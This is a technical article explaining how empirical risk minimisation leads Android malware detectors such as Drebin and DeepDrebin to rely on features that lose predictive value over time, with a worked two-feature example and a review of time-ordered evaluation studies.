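# Why empirical risk minimisation produces malware detectors that rely on unstable features

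## How malware detectors are trained, and how malware changes

A malware detector is a program that sorts other programs into malicious ones (malware) and legitimate ones (goodware). Researchers who build detectors for Android phones mostly use machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from many apps of both kinds which properties go with malware. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) note in *TESSERACT* that published scores reach 0.99 out of 1, but such detectors do badly on malware from later years. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled about a million Android apps dated 2013 to 2025 and trained a standard model on apps from the first two years. The model missed under 2% of the malware among apps from those years that were kept out of training, 51% of the malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of the malware from 2018 onwards. One explanation is the training method,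 empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which rewards any property that separated malware from goodware in the pooled past data, whether or not it continues to do so.

### From an app to a row of zeros and ones

An Android app is an archive file containing compiled code and a manifest, which declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. A detector can read both without running the app. The best-known method for doing this is Drebin (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014). It collects eight groups of features, which are measured properties of a program. Several groups concern API calls, which are calls to functions that Android provides to apps.

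| Group | Source | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | manifest | hardware the app requests | camera, GPS |
| Requested permissions | manifest | permissions the app asks for | `SEND_SMS` |
| App components | manifest | names of the app's screens, services and other parts | a service name shared by several variants of one family |
| Filtered intents | manifest | system messages the app listens for | `BOOT_COMPLETED`, sent after a restart |
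| Restricted API calls | code | calls that Android guards with a permission | `sendTextMessage()` |
| Used permissions | code | permissions those guarded calls need | `SEND_SMS` |
| Suspicious API calls | code | calls frequent in malware | `getDeviceId()`, `Runtime.exec()` |
| Network addresses | code | IP addresses, hostnames and URLs | the server an app reports to |

Every distinct string found in the training apps gets its own position in a vector. An app's vector has a 1 for each string the app contains and a 0 everywhere else, and nearly all of its entries are 0. Arp and colleagues ended up with about 545,000 positions. Kan and colleagues, with more apps, got over two million and kept the 10,000 that received the most weight in a first round of training. The list of positions is fixed at training time, so the detector cannot take into account a permission or web address that first appears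 a year later.

Some of these strings come from a short official list, and developers can change the rest whenever they like. *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection* (Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues, 2024) separates features that the Android framework defines, such as API calls and hardware, from features that developers make up, such as component names and web addresses.

The training apps also need labels, and nobody can inspect a million apps by hand. Researchers rely on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus engines and reports how many flag it. Arp and colleagues called an app malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it, and they excluded adware. Kan and colleagues count zero flags as goodware and four or more as malware. They discard the apps in between, about 9% of those in AndroZoo, the public archive behind most of the later collections. Minnei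 and colleagues require ten flags for malware. The labels therefore reflect the combined results of other detectors. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that a strict threshold may leave only malware that is easier to detect.

### What the detector computes, and what training asks of it

Drebin's classifier is a linear support vector machine. Training gives each feature *s* a weight *w*ₛ, and the score of an app is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

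f(x) = Σ *w*ₛ, over all features *s* in app x

The detector flags an app if the sum of its feature weights exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, the FakeInstaller family hides in repackaged copies of popular apps and sends expensive text messages. Arp and colleagues found that, on average, the call `sendSMS` added 1.12 to the score of the family's members, the permission `SEND_SMS` added 0.84 and telephony hardware added 0.57, for a total of 2.53. The weights define a flat boundary between malicious and benign apps, and training a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin on either side.

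DeepDrebin feeds the same zeros and ones into a neural network. Kan and colleagues' version has two hidden layers of 200 units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on only if it is positive. A final layer gives one number for malware and one for goodware. During training, a random half of the hidden units are switched off at each step, a standard way to keep the network from memorising the examples. The network can learn to treat a permission as a sign of malware only when a particular call accompanies it, whereas a plain weighted sum has to give the permission the same weight in every app.

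Different as they are, ERM drives the training of both. For *n* training apps with vectors x₁ to xₙ and labels y₁ to yₙ, it looks for the adjustable numbers θ (the weights) that make the average loss smallest:

R(θ) = (1/n) × ( ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) )

The loss ℓ grows as the detector's output gets further from the true label. A support vector machine typically uses the hinge loss, which is zero for an app that lies on the correct side of the decision boundary by a sufficient margin. It also penalises large weights, which widens the margin. Neural detectors usually use cross-entropy, which is largest for confident mistakes.

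This formula doesn't use dates, so shuffling the apps or scrambling their timestamps does not change R. A feature that marked malware evenly throughout the training period can get the same weight as one that marked it heavily for three months and then stopped, provided their pooled counts are the same.

The usual justification for minimising R is the assumption that the samples are independent and identically distributed. This means that each app, past or future, is a separate draw from one unchanging population, in which every combination of features and label has a fixed probability. If that holds, a low average loss on a large past sample carries over to new apps. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TIF* that ERM, by treating apps from different periods as one stationary sample, encourages the model to rely on associations that are predictive on average but unstable over time.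 A fall in accuracy does not by itself establish this cause, because the new malware might be hard to detect however the detector was trained.

### Shuffled tests and tests in time order

Developers normally divide their labelled apps into three sets, and how they divide them affects the results a lot. They use the training set to fit θ, the validation set to choose settings such as the size of the penalty on weights, and the test set to compute the final score.

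Arp and colleagues trained their detector on a random two thirds of their apps and tested it on the rest. They repeated this ten times, and the detector caught 94% of the test malware while flagging 1% of the goodware. A similar procedure, *k*-fold cross-validation, splits the data at random into *k* parts, tests a model on each part after training it on the others, and averages the results. With either method, the training set contains apps newer than some of the test apps. It also almost certainly contains relatives of nearly every test sample. Malware comes in families that share code or purpose, and Kan and colleagues point out that random folds are likely to place at least one member of each family in training.

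In the original Drebin experiments, the detector had difficulty finding a malware family when Arp and colleagues kept the whole family out of the training set. Putting ten members back raised average detection by more than 25 percent, because members of a family are often the same repackaged app with slight modifications. A random split therefore largely tests whether a detector recognises families from its training set.

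In a time-ordered split, every training sample is older than every test sample, as in actual use, and the scores of both Drebin and DeepDrebin fall sharply. Zheng and colleagues, for example, train on apps from 2014 and test on apps from 2015 to June 2025. They also take their validation set from 2014, a common practice that favours settings suited to the training year.

Ordering samples by time is also only as reliable as their dates. Chow and colleagues note that the date stored in an app's code file is easy to alter, and that Android's development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. They also report that their industrial contacts still see malware samples circulating years after they first appeared.

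### What changes from year to year

Malware authors usually modify existing malware, and a modified member of a family is called a variant. Zheng and colleagues decompiled two versions of Airpush, a family that pushes advertisements to users. The 2014 version ran a timer that triggered a notification every 24 hours. Android 8.0 then restricted what apps can do in the background, and the later version instead starts its notification service from a system broadcast and holds a lock that keeps the phone awake. Both versions have the same purpose and share several Drebin features, including the internet permission and the call that posts a notification.

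Malware families also appear and disappear. Minnei and colleagues regard new families as fairly rare compared with new variants of existing ones, but the yearly counts of Haque and colleagues show considerable turnover. Of the 635 families present in 2019, 259 were absent from all earlier years of the collection, and only ten families appear in every year to 2024. A further 150,000 samples, two fifths of all the malware, do not share a family with any other sample. Both descriptions may be right, since a new family can have very few members.

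The mix of malware families can shift even among those the training set covers. Dowgin, one of the dominant families in the 2014 training data of Zheng and colleagues, gradually disappears in later years, while Artemis, a new family, makes up a growing share. A feature typical of Dowgin then loses most of its value as a sign of malware, even though no Dowgin app has changed.

Android gets a new version about once a year, which adds functions and permissions and removes old ones, and goodware changes along with it. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured how far the features of each class had moved from their 2013 distribution. Goodware had moved further than malware, above all in features that describe which functions call which. Yet Haque and colleagues found that the share of goodware their model wrongly flagged stayed low, at 2.7% in the training years and 1.3% from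 2018 onwards, and they suggest that goodware behaves more consistently over time. These findings, which come from overlapping teams using the same archive, could both be true, because new goodware can be full of unfamiliar functions and still lack the features that a detector counts against an app.

That case depends on the difference between how common a feature is and what its presence indicates about the label. Suppose a tenth of all apps are malware, a tenth of all apps request permission to send text messages, and six in ten of those that request it are malware. If a fifth of apps request it next year and six in ten of them are malware, the feature has become more common but its link with malware is unchanged. If instead a tenth still request it but only one in ten of those is malware, the permission no longer helps distinguish malware from other apps, and the weight learned for it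 in training now produces errors. The first change is in P(x), the distribution of features, and the second is in P(y | x), the probability of the label given the features. Papers on malware commonly call both "concept drift".

The ERM explanation concerns unstable features, which are those whose link with the malware label weakens, vanishes or reverses over time. A change in P(x) alone can also hurt a detector's performance, by filling the test set with kinds of app that were scarce in training. But a statistic that tracks only how often features occur cannot show that a detector relied on unstable ones.

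### Measuring the loss

Accuracy, the share of all apps judged correctly, is of little use when malware is rare. If one app in ten is malicious, a detector that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. Researchers use these measures instead:

- Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware.
- Recall is the share of malware that the detector flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low.
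- Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for malware and the F1 for goodware.

If a detector is tested on 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malware, and it catches 39 of the malware apps and wrongly flags 13 goodware apps, its precision is 39/52 = 0.75 and its recall is 39/100 = 0.39. These match Drebin's averages over four years of later apps in the tests by Kan and colleagues. The F1 for malware is then about 0.51. If goodware is treated as the class to find, the detector passes 948 apps, of which 887 are goodware and 61 are missed malware, so precision is 887/948, recall is 887/900, and F1 is about 0.96. Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is about 0.74. The same decisions therefore look like those of a mediocre detector when scored by macro-F1 and a failing one when scored by F1 for malware.

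To condense several test periods into one number, Kan and colleagues define the area under time, AUT. With scores P₁ to Pₘ in *m* successive periods,

AUT = ( (P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (Pₘ₋₁ + Pₘ)/2 ) / (m − 1)

AUT runs from 0 to 1, and P can be any of the measures above. Successive scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 give an AUT of (0.7 + 0.45)/2 = 0.575. A detector that scored 0.575 throughout would have the same AUT, so AUT does not show when the decay happened.

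AUT also depends on which metric is used for P and on the apps and labels used to compute it. For DeepDrebin trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the following twelve months, Kan and colleagues report an AUT of 0.69, while Zheng and colleagues report 0.859. Kan and colleagues use the F1 score for malware. Zheng and colleagues list macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for malware and goodware, among their metrics. If the goodware F1 were 0.97, for example, averaging it with 0.69 would give 0.83. The two studies also use different apps and label thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the choice of F1 score.

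The proportion of malware in the test set also affects F1. The F1 of Haque and colleagues' model fell from 0.97 in its training years to 0.59 in 2016–17 and 0.47 in 2018–25. Kamol and colleagues used Drebin-style features and training data from 2013, and their F1 fell from about 0.9 on the next year's apps to about 0.4 and then about 0.3. But the 2025 portion of the LAMDA collection contains only 23 malware samples, alongside 44,640 goodware apps. A detector that flags 1.3% of that goodware raises about 580 false alarms, so its F1 cannot exceed about 0.07 even if it catches all 23 malware samples. Recall does not depend on the proportion of malware, and malware was plentiful in 2016–17, so the half of that period's malware that went undetected is stronger evidence of decay than the fall in F1.

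Scores can differ even when the measure and the years are the same. Chow and colleagues ran five detectors on two well-regarded collections, both in time order and covering 2014 to 2018, and every detector scored higher on one of them. This easier collection required 15 VirusTotal flags to label an app as malware, while the other required four. It also drew its apps from different markets and dated them differently. New malware families steadily replaced old ones in the harder collection but showed no clear trend in the easier one. A higher score for one training method than another is therefore informative only if both were tested on the same apps, with the same labels and split.

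## A two-feature detector worked by hand

We can compute exactly what ERM does with an unstable feature in a small invented example. Suppose that half of all apps are malware and that a detector uses only two features, S and U, each of which indicates either malware or goodware. S, the stable feature, matches an app's true label 80% of the time in every period. U matches it 95% of the time in early 2014, 85% in late 2014 and 60% in 2015. Within each class, whether S is right about an app is independent of whether U is. The developer trains the detector on equal numbers of apps from each half of 2014 and deploys it in 2015.

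### What ERM learns from 2014

Pooled over 2014, U matches the label 90% of the time. Among apps where U points to malware, then, malware outnumbers goodware by nine to one. Where S points to malware, the odds are four to one. Because the features are independent within each class, the odds multiply and their logarithms add. With +1 for a feature that points to malware and −1 for one that points to goodware,

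log-odds of malware = (ln 9) × U + (ln 4) × S = 2.20 × U + 1.39 × S

Cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probability for each combination of features equals the actual share of malware among apps with that combination. These two weights achieve this for all four combinations, so with enough apps ERM arrives at them, and a neural network could not do better. (With Drebin's 1 and 0 in place of +1 and −1, the weights double and a constant enters the sum, but no decision changes.)

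When the features disagree, the larger weight wins. U therefore decides every disagreement, and S affects only how confident the detector is. Out of every 100 apps:

| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Both features match the label | 72 | 48 |
| Only U matches | 18 | 12 |
| Only S matches | 8 | 32 |
| Neither matches | 2 | 8 |
| Correct decisions by the ERM detector | 90 | 60 |
| Correct decisions using S alone | 80 | 80 |

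Following U is the right policy for 2014, when U is correct in 18 of the 26 disagreements, but in 2015 it is correct in only 12 of 44. The detector is also overconfident in 2015. When the features agree, it assigns its verdict a probability of 97%, but only 86% of those verdicts are right. Its average cross-entropy rises from 0.25 in 2014 to 0.72 in 2015, which is worse than the 0.69 of a detector that assigns every app a probability of 50%.

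Accuracy falls by 30 points, and reliance on U accounts for 20 of them. The other 10 are unavoidable, because the best possible rule for these two features is only 80% accurate in 2015. A real detector's accuracy can decline for both reasons.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues trained neural networks on a very similar problem, deciding whether a handwritten digit was below five. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured the images red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training group, 90% in the other and 10% in the test group. By the same arithmetic as above, the best rule for the pooled training data follows colour and should score 85% in training and 10% in the test. The ERM network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A network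 trained on uncoloured images scored about 73% on both.

The training score is above 85%, so the network must also have memorised some individual images. Otherwise it behaved much as the calculation predicts. However, the reversal of colour at test time is more severe than U's decline to 60%, and both examples use numbers chosen to make the stronger feature fail. They show that ERM can produce this kind of decay, but finding out how often malware features behave like U requires empirical data.

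### Shuffling when testing and when choosing a model

Developers shuffle their data when they test a detector, when they choose between versions of it, and when they train it. Shuffling has different consequences in each case.

Suppose the developer tests the detector by cross-validation on apps from 2014. Each random fold contains about equal numbers of early and late apps, so U matches about 90% of the labels and the detector scores about 90% in every fold. These scores estimate accuracy only on further apps from 2014, though their close agreement can look like evidence of reliability. On apps from 2015, the detector's accuracy is 60%.

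Random tests can also rank methods in the wrong order. Here the U detector scores ten points higher than one that uses S alone in random tests, but twenty points lower in 2015. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of tabular data sets, compares random test sets with test sets from a later period. Both the ranking of the model types and the gaps between their scores differed between the two kinds of test set.

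Choosing a model on a random validation set has the same defect, since U scores 90% there and S scores 80%. A time-ordered validation set is more informative. If the developer trains on early 2014 and validates on late 2014, U drops from 95% to 85%, which is a clear warning. But 85% is still higher than S's 80%, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring detector picks U again. Ordinary model selection compares current scores and doesn't extend the trend, which would have helped here because another ten-point fall would put U at 75%, below S.

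Holding back the newest apps for validation also has a drawback, because it leaves only older apps for training. In the example, a detector fitted only to early 2014 has a cross-entropy of 0.94 in 2015, compared with 0.72 for one fitted to all of 2014 and 0.62 for one fitted only to late 2014. All three follow U and score 60%, but detectors trained on older data are more overconfident.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that this drawback can be substantial. Using the TabReD data sets, they always tested on later data and changed only how they divided the earlier data between training and validation. Random division gave markedly better models than the usual time-ordered division, although results varied more from run to run. It did better partly because the time-ordered division leaves a gap between the training data and the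 test period. A time-ordered division they designed to shorten this gap did about as well as random division, with steadier results. So a developer can reasonably shuffle the earlier data for model selection, provided the final test stays in time order.

### Does shuffling prevent a detector from learning stable features?

In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Zheng and colleagues argued that shuffling the training samples stops a model from learning stable features. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the average loss R is the same in any order. If a developer keeps the 2014 apps in date order, the best weights are still 2.20 and 1.39.

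Order matters only to the procedure that searches for the minimum. Neural detectors typically train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes one sample or a small batch at a time and moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss on it. Safran and Shamir (2019), in *How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?*, analysed several ways of ordering the samples, all aimed at the same average loss. They assume a loss with a single minimum and a constant step size. In the simplest such problems, the error left after *k* passes over *n* samples shrinks at these rates:

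| Order of the samples | Remaining error, up to a constant | With *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same fixed order in every pass | 1/*k*² | 0.01 |
| One shuffle, then that order in every pass | 1/(*nk*²) | 0.00001 |
| New shuffle before every pass | 1/(*nk*)² + 1/(*nk*³) | about 0.000001 |

Shuffling therefore brings the weights closer to the minimum in the same amount of training. Without it, each pass over the 2014 apps would end with the late ones, and large steps could leave U's weight somewhat nearer to 1.73, the value that suits late 2014. That is still larger than S's weight of 1.39, so the detector would still follow U whenever the two features disagree.

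A neural network's loss can have many low points, and training on the samples in a different order may lead to a different one. *On Convergence of Incremental Gradient for Non-Convex Smooth Functions* (2023) extends the analysis to such losses under arbitrary orderings, where the objective is again an average over a fixed set of samples. Presenting the samples in date order does not make that objective favour the stable features.

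The preprint's claim does come close to a real problem, which is that pooling discards the dates. Suppose the developer fits the two halves of 2014 separately:

| Training data | Weight for U | Weight for S |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | 2.94 | 1.39 |
| Late 2014 | 1.73 | 1.39 |
| A random half of 2014 | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| The other random half | 2.20 | 1.39 |

The developer can identify U as the unstable feature from the first two rows, before any data from 2015 exist. With 1,000 apps in each half, chance would typically move a weight by only 0.1 or 0.2, so the difference between 2.94 and 1.73 would be too large to attribute to chance. The difference disappears if the developer shuffles the apps before dividing them. In a real detector, many features occur in only a few apps, so their weights would differ much more between periods by chance.

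Arjovsky and colleagues had made this argument in 2019. In their terminology, a group of training samples with its own distribution, such as one time window, is an environment. They note that the people who compiled the standard set of handwritten digits carefully mixed the writers so that training and test images would resemble each other. Mixing made the test easier and removed the evidence of what stays the same from one writer to the next. When researchers shuffle data, Arjovsky and colleagues write, they "destroy information about how the data distribution changes". The paper adds that two random subsets of a large data set do not count as diverse environments, because both follow the same distribution. Training methods that penalise associations which differ between environments therefore need groups formed by date or another meaningful variable.

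In the later version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues no longer blame shuffling. They correctly attribute the failure to "flattening" samples from different times into one objective, so a developer gains nothing by removing the shuffling alone.

That version also defines a feature as stable if the share of apps containing it stays close to its share in the training set. U would meet this definition, because in the example its errors on malware and on goodware cancel out, so it points to malware in exactly half of all apps in every period. The same paper also measures discriminability, the difference between a feature's frequency in malware and its frequency in goodware. For U, this falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and then to 0.20, while for S it stays at 0.60. A search for unstable features has to use this second kind of measure.

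### Why a trained detector may rely on U even more than it should

So far, U has received weight because it carried information about the 2014 labels that S lacked. In practice, models trained by ERM often use a feature like U even when S matches the label every time, although the best rule would then ignore U.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two mechanisms that make empirical risk minimisation rely on unstable features. They studied deliberately easy tasks, in which the stable features alone separate the classes perfectly with a linear boundary.

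One depends on the preference for wide margins. If many boundaries separate the training data perfectly, long training of a linear model by gradient descent tends towards the one that a support vector machine would pick, which needs the smallest weights. Fitting more samples takes larger weights, as Nagarajan and colleagues observed on image data. An unstable feature offers a saving. It can handle the majority of samples, those where it matches the label, and the stable features then need only enough weight for the remaining minority. Let *r* be the weight size (the length of the weight vector) that the stable features need for the minority alone, divided by what they need for all the samples. With the unstable feature coded as ±1, its weight *w* in the widest-margin classifier satisfies

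1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

If *r* is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. As the minority grows and *r* approaches 1, the upper limit falls to zero. So a feature that is right about nearly every training sample gets a large weight even though the classifier doesn't need it.

The second mechanism arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, every sample has about the same loss, so the first steps change each weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that its feature matches the label. When *p* is 90%, 2*p* − 1 is 0.8. Later steps should undo this change, but they are small because the losses are small by then. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the unstable feature's share of the output shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, so training for a million units of time instead of a thousand only halves it.

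To isolate this effect, they built an image set in which an added feature was unrelated to the label, then copied the images whose feature matched the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying images does not move the widest-margin boundary, but networks trained on the set with copies relied more on the added feature. A large malware family of repackaged copies of one app could similarly make a detector rely more on that app's incidental features, though the experiment used only images.

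The numerical scale of a feature also matters. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 samples with one stable feature that always matched the label, one unstable feature that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. The unstable feature's values were ten times as large as the stable one's, so a tenth of the weight had the same effect on the output. The model classified every training sample correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than guessing, when the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. It had relied on the unstable feature for most training samples and used the noise features to fit the exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that, in the same setting, a linear model that gives all samples an equal margin depends only on the stable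 feature.

Drebin's features are all 0 or 1, so none has ten times the scale of another, but features that appear together have a similar effect. If a piece of shared code adds dozens of strings to every app that contains it, each string needs only a small weight for the group to dominate the score.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat repetition and scale as two forms of what they call availability, the ease with which a model can extract a feature. They compared trained models with the best possible classifier for the same data, and counted as bias only the reliance on the shortcut that exceeded that classifier's. In one test the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's scale was 64 times as large. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did, and the bias grew with depth.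 Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of units like DeepDrebin's was enough to produce it. A shortcut may also become more available as its correlation with the true label rises, as *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports.

Linear models are nearly unbiased in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues but fail badly in those of Puli and colleagues, probably because the data differ. In the first study the classes overlap and there are no noise features, so no linear boundary fits every sample and the loss has one best solution, whatever the scale of the features. In the second, the data allow many perfect solutions, and the margin determines which one training approaches. A Drebin detector with hundreds of thousands of features is probably closer to the second case, so its linearity gives little protection.

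*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks trained on constructed data where every feature was perfectly predictive relied only on the simplest one. Even when the data also had 249 complex features, scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect.

A larger training set can weaken this bias or make matters worse. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

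cost = bits to describe the rule + *N* × extra bits per label caused by the rule's errors

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the number of samples *N*, so a complex rule that predicts better than a simple one has the lower total only when there is enough data. In the two-feature example, adding S to a detector that uses only U saves about 0.1 bits per app. If describing how to use S took 100 bits, the detector would start using S after roughly 950 apps. It would still follow U whenever the two features disagreed, however many more apps from 2014 the developer added.

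Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits that also carried small watermarks. In one set-up, networks trained on more data switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape, which was the stable feature. In another, more data made them switch from shape to the watermarks, which were highly predictive in training but hard to learn because the network had to memorise many separate patterns. The data set sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. Training a malware detector on more apps from the same period may therefore not stop it relying on unstable features, since more data can also lead it to learn intricate patterns that hold only in that period.

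### When ERM does no harm

ERM is sound for a sufficiently flexible detector if P(y | x), the probability of the label given the features, stays the same and the training set covers the kinds of app that appear later. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that P(y | x) is often stable when people label inputs by examining them, because they judge inputs in much the same way everywhere.

Although antivirus engines derive their verdicts from the app itself, that argument doesn't show that malware detection is safe, because a Drebin-style detector works from a list of strings. Two apps can contain the same strings but different code, so the share of malware among apps with a given list can change even if no individual app's label does.

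Arjovsky and colleagues also consider the case where some rule available to the detector makes no errors in any period. Aiming for zero training error then makes sense if the training data come from many different environments. But in the experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues and of Puli and colleagues, such a rule was available and training still produced a different one. In the easy tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues define, linear models avoid the unstable feature when neither of the two mechanisms they identify is present.

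An unstable feature can also be too weak to change any prediction. If the developer adds an equal number of apps from 2015 to the training set, U matches the label 75% of the time overall and its weight drops to 1.10. S has a weight of 1.39, so the detector now follows S whenever the two features disagree, and plain ERM scores 80% in 2015. With thousands of features the outcome is less clear-cut, because many small weights can add up.

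A feature can also be the right one to use while its reliability is declining. U was already becoming less reliable during 2014, but using it was still better than using S throughout that year. If U's reliability had levelled off at 85%, the ERM detector would have scored 85% in 2015, five points more than a detector that used only S.

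## Drebin and DeepDrebin under cross-validation and in time order

The detector in the worked example scored 90% in random tests and 60% a year later. Real detectors can lose more. In 2019 Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues published the first version of *TESSERACT*, a study of 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin's F1 for malware was 0.91 in ten-fold cross-validation, but 0.58 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years. The F1 of MaMaDroid, a detector based on which functions call which, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from data that was 86% malware.

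Kan and colleagues extended the collection to the end of 2018, for a total of 259,230 apps, 26,387 of them malware. They kept malware at about 10% of each month's apps because most estimates put its share of all Android apps between 6% and 10%. Both detectors were still trained only on apps from 2014, but the test data now covered four years. Both used the reduced list of 10,000 features, chosen from the 2014 apps.

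### Four ways to split the apps

The main results are F1 scores for malware, with about 10% malware in both training and test sets:

| Choice of training and test apps | Drebin, 2014–16 | Drebin, 2014–18 | DeepDrebin, 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and goodware from different years | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
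| All training apps older than all test apps | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Only the test in the last row resembles actual use. Over its 48 test months, the AUT, which is the average of the monthly scores, is 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin.

The F1 of 0.36 for DeepDrebin is doubtful. Over the four test years, Kan and colleagues count 16,452 errors for Drebin and 17,891 for DeepDrebin, and the two detectors miss almost the same amount of malware. These counts imply an F1 of about 0.47 for Drebin, which matches the table, but about 0.45 for DeepDrebin. The 0.36 may come from a different training run or be a misprint. If 0.45 is correct, both detectors lose nearly 0.4 when tested in time order.

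Scores are higher in the second row than in the last because some test apps are older than the training apps. A detector trained on one member of an old family will probably recognise the earlier members too.

In the third row, the test malware is newer than the training malware, but the goodware comes from different years than the malware, which can happen when researchers take the two classes from separate collections. If the training goodware dates from 2016 and the training malware from 2014, a function that Android introduced in 2015 occurs only in the training goodware. ERM then produces a detector that uses the function as evidence of goodware, although it reveals only the app's date. This mistake raises the score if the test goodware is also newer than the test malware, but lowers it if the test malware is recent enough to use the function, because the detector then misses that malware.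 That may be why this kind of split inflated Drebin's score in 2019 but lowered it in the extended study.

Detectors also learn other accidental differences between collections. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues combined goodware from Google Play with malware from Chinese markets. The address `play.google.com` became one of the five features that most strongly indicated goodware. When Chow and colleagues took goodware from one group of markets and malware from another, Drebin and DeepDrebin both scored 0.90. When they swapped the two groups in the test set only, Drebin's score fell to 0.08 and DeepDrebin's to 0.07.

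### How random folds inflate the score

In ten-fold cross-validation, the detector trains on nine tenths of the apps each time. If the data contain one other app from a test app's family, the chance that it falls into the same fold, and so is missing from training, is about one in ten. With two such apps, the chance that both are missing is about one in a hundred, and with four it is one in ten thousand. Cross-validation therefore almost never tests the detector on a family that has several apps in the data but none in the training set. In the time-ordered test, every family that appeared after 2014 is absent from the training set.

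Many related apps can produce exactly the same row of zeros and ones, so the detector cannot tell them apart. When Surendran (2021), in *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets*, removed exact duplicates from the original Drebin collection, detectors based on API calls caught a smaller share of the malware, 0.91 instead of 0.95. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) reports that models trained on data with large groups of very similar apps give less weight to small groups. The same large groups then dominate the test score.

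With random folds, a detector tested on apps from 2016 has also learned from apps from 2017 and 2018, including new goodware and later versions of the same malware. This matters even for malware families the detector knows. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested two programs that assign malware to families, using only families present in both the training and test periods. Both did much worse on samples from later years than in random five-fold tests. Random folds provide training samples from the same family and period as the test sample, which are more useful than older ones.

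A time-ordered split keeps later apps out of the training data, but it doesn't remove the duplicates. In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) re-examined detectors that learn from a few newly labelled apps each month. Although the tests were in time order, 10% to 40% of the test apps had exactly the same features as some training app. On apps from 2020 and 2021, a linear support vector machine with 50 new labels a month missed 49% of the malware in the full test set and 58% when the duplicates were removed from it.

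Such copies occur in practice, so including them isn't a mistake in the way that training on future apps is. But a simple signature can catch an exact copy of known malware, so the detector is needed mainly for other malware. Copies can also change which model looks best. In another comparison by Liu and colleagues, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) outperformed a neural network that takes an app's call structure as input. After they removed the copies, the network did better in seven of eight test periods. If the *TESSERACT* data contain many copies too, even 0.47 overstates how well Drebin handles unfamiliar apps.

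### Three constraints on a fair test

Kan and colleagues derive three rules from these comparisons:

- **Time order.** Every training app must be older than every test app.
- **Matching dates.** In each test period, malware and goodware must come from the same dates. The training data should also satisfy this rule, or the detector may learn to tell dates apart.
- **A realistic share of malware.** Malware must be about as common in the test set as among the apps that the detector will meet in use.

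The last rule matters because F1 depends on the mix of apps. The detector in the earlier F1 example scored 0.51 on 100 malicious and 900 legitimate apps. With the proportions reversed, it would catch 351 of 900 malicious apps and wrongly flag one or two of 100 legitimate ones. Its F1 would rise to about 0.56, even though the detector is unchanged. The effect is much larger when the training data is also 90% malware. Drebin then reaches an F1 of 0.80 and DeepDrebin 0.84 in time order, while both reach 0.98 under cross-validation.

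The rule covers only the test set, so developers can choose any share of malware for training. Cross-validation is still useful for estimating how a detector would perform if software stopped changing, as long as the other two rules are met.

### Missed malware and false alarms

Most of the loss in F1 comes from missed malware. The four test years contain roughly 20,500 malicious apps and 181,000 legitimate ones. Drebin misses 13,251 of the malicious apps, nearly two thirds, and wrongly flags 3,201 of the legitimate ones, just under 2%. Eliminating the false alarms would raise its F1 only from 0.47 to about 0.52, whereas catching all the malware with the same false alarms would raise it to about 0.93.

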